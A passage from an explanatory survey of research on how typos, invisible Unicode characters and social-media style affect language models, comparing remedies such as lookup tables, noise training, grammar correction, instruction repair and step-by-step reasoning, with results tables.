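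Leaving every word unchanged scores zero, and a program that makes more wrong changes than correct ones scores below zero. The simplest method tested is a lookup table, which replaces each word with its most frequent replacement in hand-cleaned training posts. ÚFAL, an older system, is a small language model trained for the task. The paper's own pipeline first detects the words that need changing, then tries a lookup table, and finally uses a large language model for the rest, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The results table covers English, and its figures for wrong changes are calculated from the published precision and recall.

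| Method | Correct changes per 100 needed | Wrong changes per 100 needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 69.2 | 4.3 | 64.9 |
| Pipeline with GPT-4o | 77.4 | 8.0 | 69.4 |
| ÚFAL | 79.0 | 8.6 | 70.4 |

Without the lookup table, GPT-4o scored 58.6, less than the table alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better. But the table would still have an advantage, because it records how the people who cleaned these posts chose to write each word.

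The two stronger methods fix eight to ten more words than the lookup table but also make about four more wrong changes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the model that reads the cleaned text. A chat model can probably read "thx" already, so correcting it gains little, while changing a name could spoil the answer. The score doesn't measure these effects because it only measures agreement with the hand-cleaned posts.

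### Noise copied from real mistakes

Grammar correction and training on noise both need examples of the errors people make. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, took theirs from collections of writing that people had corrected by hand. Their program, KaziText, works in four steps:

1. It counts how often a group of writers makes each of eight kinds of error. These are missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, punctuation errors, missing or extra spaces, wrong word order, and common substitutions such as "a" for "the".
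2. It measures how much the number of errors varies from sentence to sentence.
3. For each clean sentence, it draws an error rate from that distribution, which the user can scale up or down.
4. It adds errors in the proportions it counted.

The resulting statistics for one group form a profile. The error rate was 4.7% of tokens for native English students, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% for people learning Czech. Only the Czech web discussions resemble social media, and none of the eight categories is specific to handles, links or hashtags.

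Náplava and colleagues altered up to 30% of the tokens in texts for several tasks, including translation and finding names. Performance fell roughly linearly as the noise increased. The decline was similar for different mixtures of errors, so they concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than its type.

They also found exceptions. Lowercasing all text reduced the score for finding names by more than 30 points in English and Czech, but by only nine in German, which also capitalizes ordinary nouns. Punctuation errors hurt translation and reading comprehension in every Czech profile. These errors followed the habits of real writers, unlike ArithmAttack's random marks.

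The punctuation result is limited because KaziText added the kinds of error cumulatively, so the punctuation errors went into text that already had misspellings and wrong endings. The evidence is also all in Czech, which has stricter comma rules than English, and the models date from 2021 or earlier.

### Training on noise compared with correcting it

Náplava and colleagues compared remedies by training one Czech-to-English translation model on clean text and another on a mixture of clean and noisy text, for the same number of steps. They also tried running the input through a grammar corrector before giving it to the clean-trained model. The test used 2,223 real sentences from users of the translation website Reverso, each with a hand-corrected version. The table gives BLEU scores.

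| System | Sentences as typed | Hand-corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained model | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Noise-trained model | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Grammar corrector, then clean-trained model | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 7.6 points. Training on noise recovered 3.7 of those points, while the grammar corrector recovered only 0.8. On the hand-corrected sentences, both remedies scored slightly below the clean-trained model.

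These figures give a rough idea of when each remedy pays. Let $q$ be the share of incoming sentences that are as noisy as the ones typed by Reverso's users, and suppose the rest are clean. Training on noise is worthwhile if

$$3.7\,q > 0.4\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.10$$

For the grammar corrector, the condition is $0.8\,q > 0.5\,(1-q)$, or $q > 0.38$. The thresholds are approximate because BLEU scores don't average exactly across sets of sentences, but the corrector clearly needs much noisier input to be worth using.

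The grammar corrector did better than noise training at finding names and labelling the grammar of each word, tasks with much less training data. Náplava and colleagues had expected this, because a model with few examples struggles to learn its task and cope with noise at once. A large translation model can learn both, and it avoids the corrector's unnecessary changes. They also found that noise training worked best when the training text had about as many errors as the test text, so a developer should measure the noise in real posts before generating noise for training.

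### Random typos and Reddit comments

Karpukhin and colleagues used much simpler noise in 2019. For each word of the training text, their program had a 60% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance each of deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping a letter. The errors changed every time the model went through the data. The table shows the effect on BLEU scores.

| Test text | Clean training | Training with typos |
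|---|---|---|
| German to English, clean | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German to English, 39% of words misspelled | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French to English, Reddit comments | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| English to French, Reddit comments | 21.1 | 20.6 |

The second row uses real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Training with random typos recovered half of the loss they caused. On the Reddit comments from MTNT, the same method raised the score by half a point in one translation direction and lowered it by half a point in the other.

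Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference to style. Reddit comments contain new words and names, foreign terms, emoticons and deliberate abbreviations, which are not random errors. One of their examples, "catho" for the French "catholique", drops five letters, whereas the training noise changed a word by one letter or swapped two. Such training can teach a model to recognise a word with a letter missing, but not what "catho" means.

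They call the result preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise. Examples of the style itself did help in Michel and Neubig's work, where brief further training on Reddit comments raised the English-to-French score by about eight points. The same explanation fits the success of noise training on the Reverso sentences if people typing into a translation box make many mistakes but use little slang.

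### Denoising inside the model

Some recent language models can read badly damaged text without a separate cleaning step. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible Unicode characters after every visible character in GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They designed this method to stop people from pasting online exam questions into chatbots, but it often failed. With one invisible character after each visible one, "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on this text fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's, in its reasoning mode, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still got 70.6% right and Qwen3-30B only 2.2%.

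The insertions split words into single letters and also add noise between the letters. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues fed clean problems to the models one character per token. Qwen3-32B lost less than three points, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. If this carries over to social media, splitting a handle into many tokens should not by itself cause a larger model much trouble.

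Two observations suggest that Qwen3-30B doesn't handle the noise by simply skipping each invisible character and copying the next letter. When it wrote out a cleaned problem, it produced whole words such as "the" as single tokens instead of copying letters. Its accuracy also depended on length, whereas a simple skipping rule should work equally well at any length. Without reasoning mode, it solved 43.4% of the noisy problems, but only 5.2% when a long irrelevant introduction, also noisy, came first. The same introduction without noise made almost no difference.

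Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize instead that the model denoises the text internally, focusing more on the real characters with each layer. As evidence, they show that some attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones, focus mainly on the real characters. A stronger test would disable those heads and check whether accuracy falls sharply on noisy text but not on clean text.

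Even if the account is right, it may not extend to social-media noise. The invisible characters appear at regular intervals and never mean anything. A model that can filter them out may not be able to ignore a random link while still using an eye-roll emoji to judge a post's sentiment.

### Instructions to remove noise

Telling the model about the noise helped considerably. Zhuo and colleagues warned the model that the problem contained meaningless invisible characters and told it to remove them before solving the problem. In another version, they included one example of a noisy problem that had been cleaned and solved. The table gives accuracy in percent with one invisible character after each visible one.

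| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to remove noise | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning mode | 43.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 57.5 | 72.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0 | 16.2 | 50.8 |

Restoring a problem with mistakes was no better than not restoring it at all. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-30B without reasoning mode answered correctly 93% of the time after restoring a problem accurately, 28% after restoring it with mistakes, and 33% when it didn't write out a clean version. The 93% is partly because the problems it restored accurately were easier. The instruction raised the share of accurately restored problems from 22% to 82%, but the model answered only 76% of those correctly.

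Telling a model to "ignore handles and links" in social-media posts would be riskier, because the question may be about a handle. The prompt could instead include a sentence naming the patterns that don't matter for the task, and a tester could compare flip rates with and without it.

Errors can also occur in the developer's own instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) damaged the instructions for three classification tasks by searching for the edits that hurt performance most. One instruction became "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it". They had the model repair its instruction before using it, either once or repeatedly until the text stopped changing or the model had made five attempts. The table shows how much accuracy fell, as a percentage of the accuracy with a clean instruction, averaged over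 Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large.

| Remedy | Misspelled words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| One repair | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Repeated repair | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Repeated repair by a model trained for it | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 |

One repair removed most of the harm from misspellings but much less of the harm from word substitutions, such as "emotion" for "sentiment". Another, perplexity smoothing, replaces important words with others that make the sentence more predictable, and it increased the harm. It may work even less well on posts full of slang and unusual names, since their rarest words often carry the meaning.

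A developer can fix an instruction once and check the result by eye, but each post has to be fixed separately, usually with nobody checking. Rewriting can itself change a model's answers, as GPT-4o's paraphrases changed GPT-5's answers in Brittlebench.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering helps most when the noise is severe but still readable. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B's reasoning mode added 1.5 points on clean problems and 14 points when one invisible character followed each visible one. With three invisible characters after each visible one, reasoning made no real difference, because the model solved fewer than 3% of the problems with or without it.

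Milder noise leaves less accuracy to recover. When Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on word-level noise, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the altered questions from 89.21% to 90.64%. But it also raised accuracy on the clean questions from 92.00% to 93.02%, so most of the improvement was unrelated to the noise. Across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers but made 1,454 correct answers wrong.

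The benefit may be small because noise also damages the reasoning. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the reasoning about two points out of 100 lower on altered questions, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to get higher ratings. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning protects against noise mainly when the noise has not damaged the reasoning. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer, so it may have lowered some ratings simply because the reasoning led towards a wrong one.
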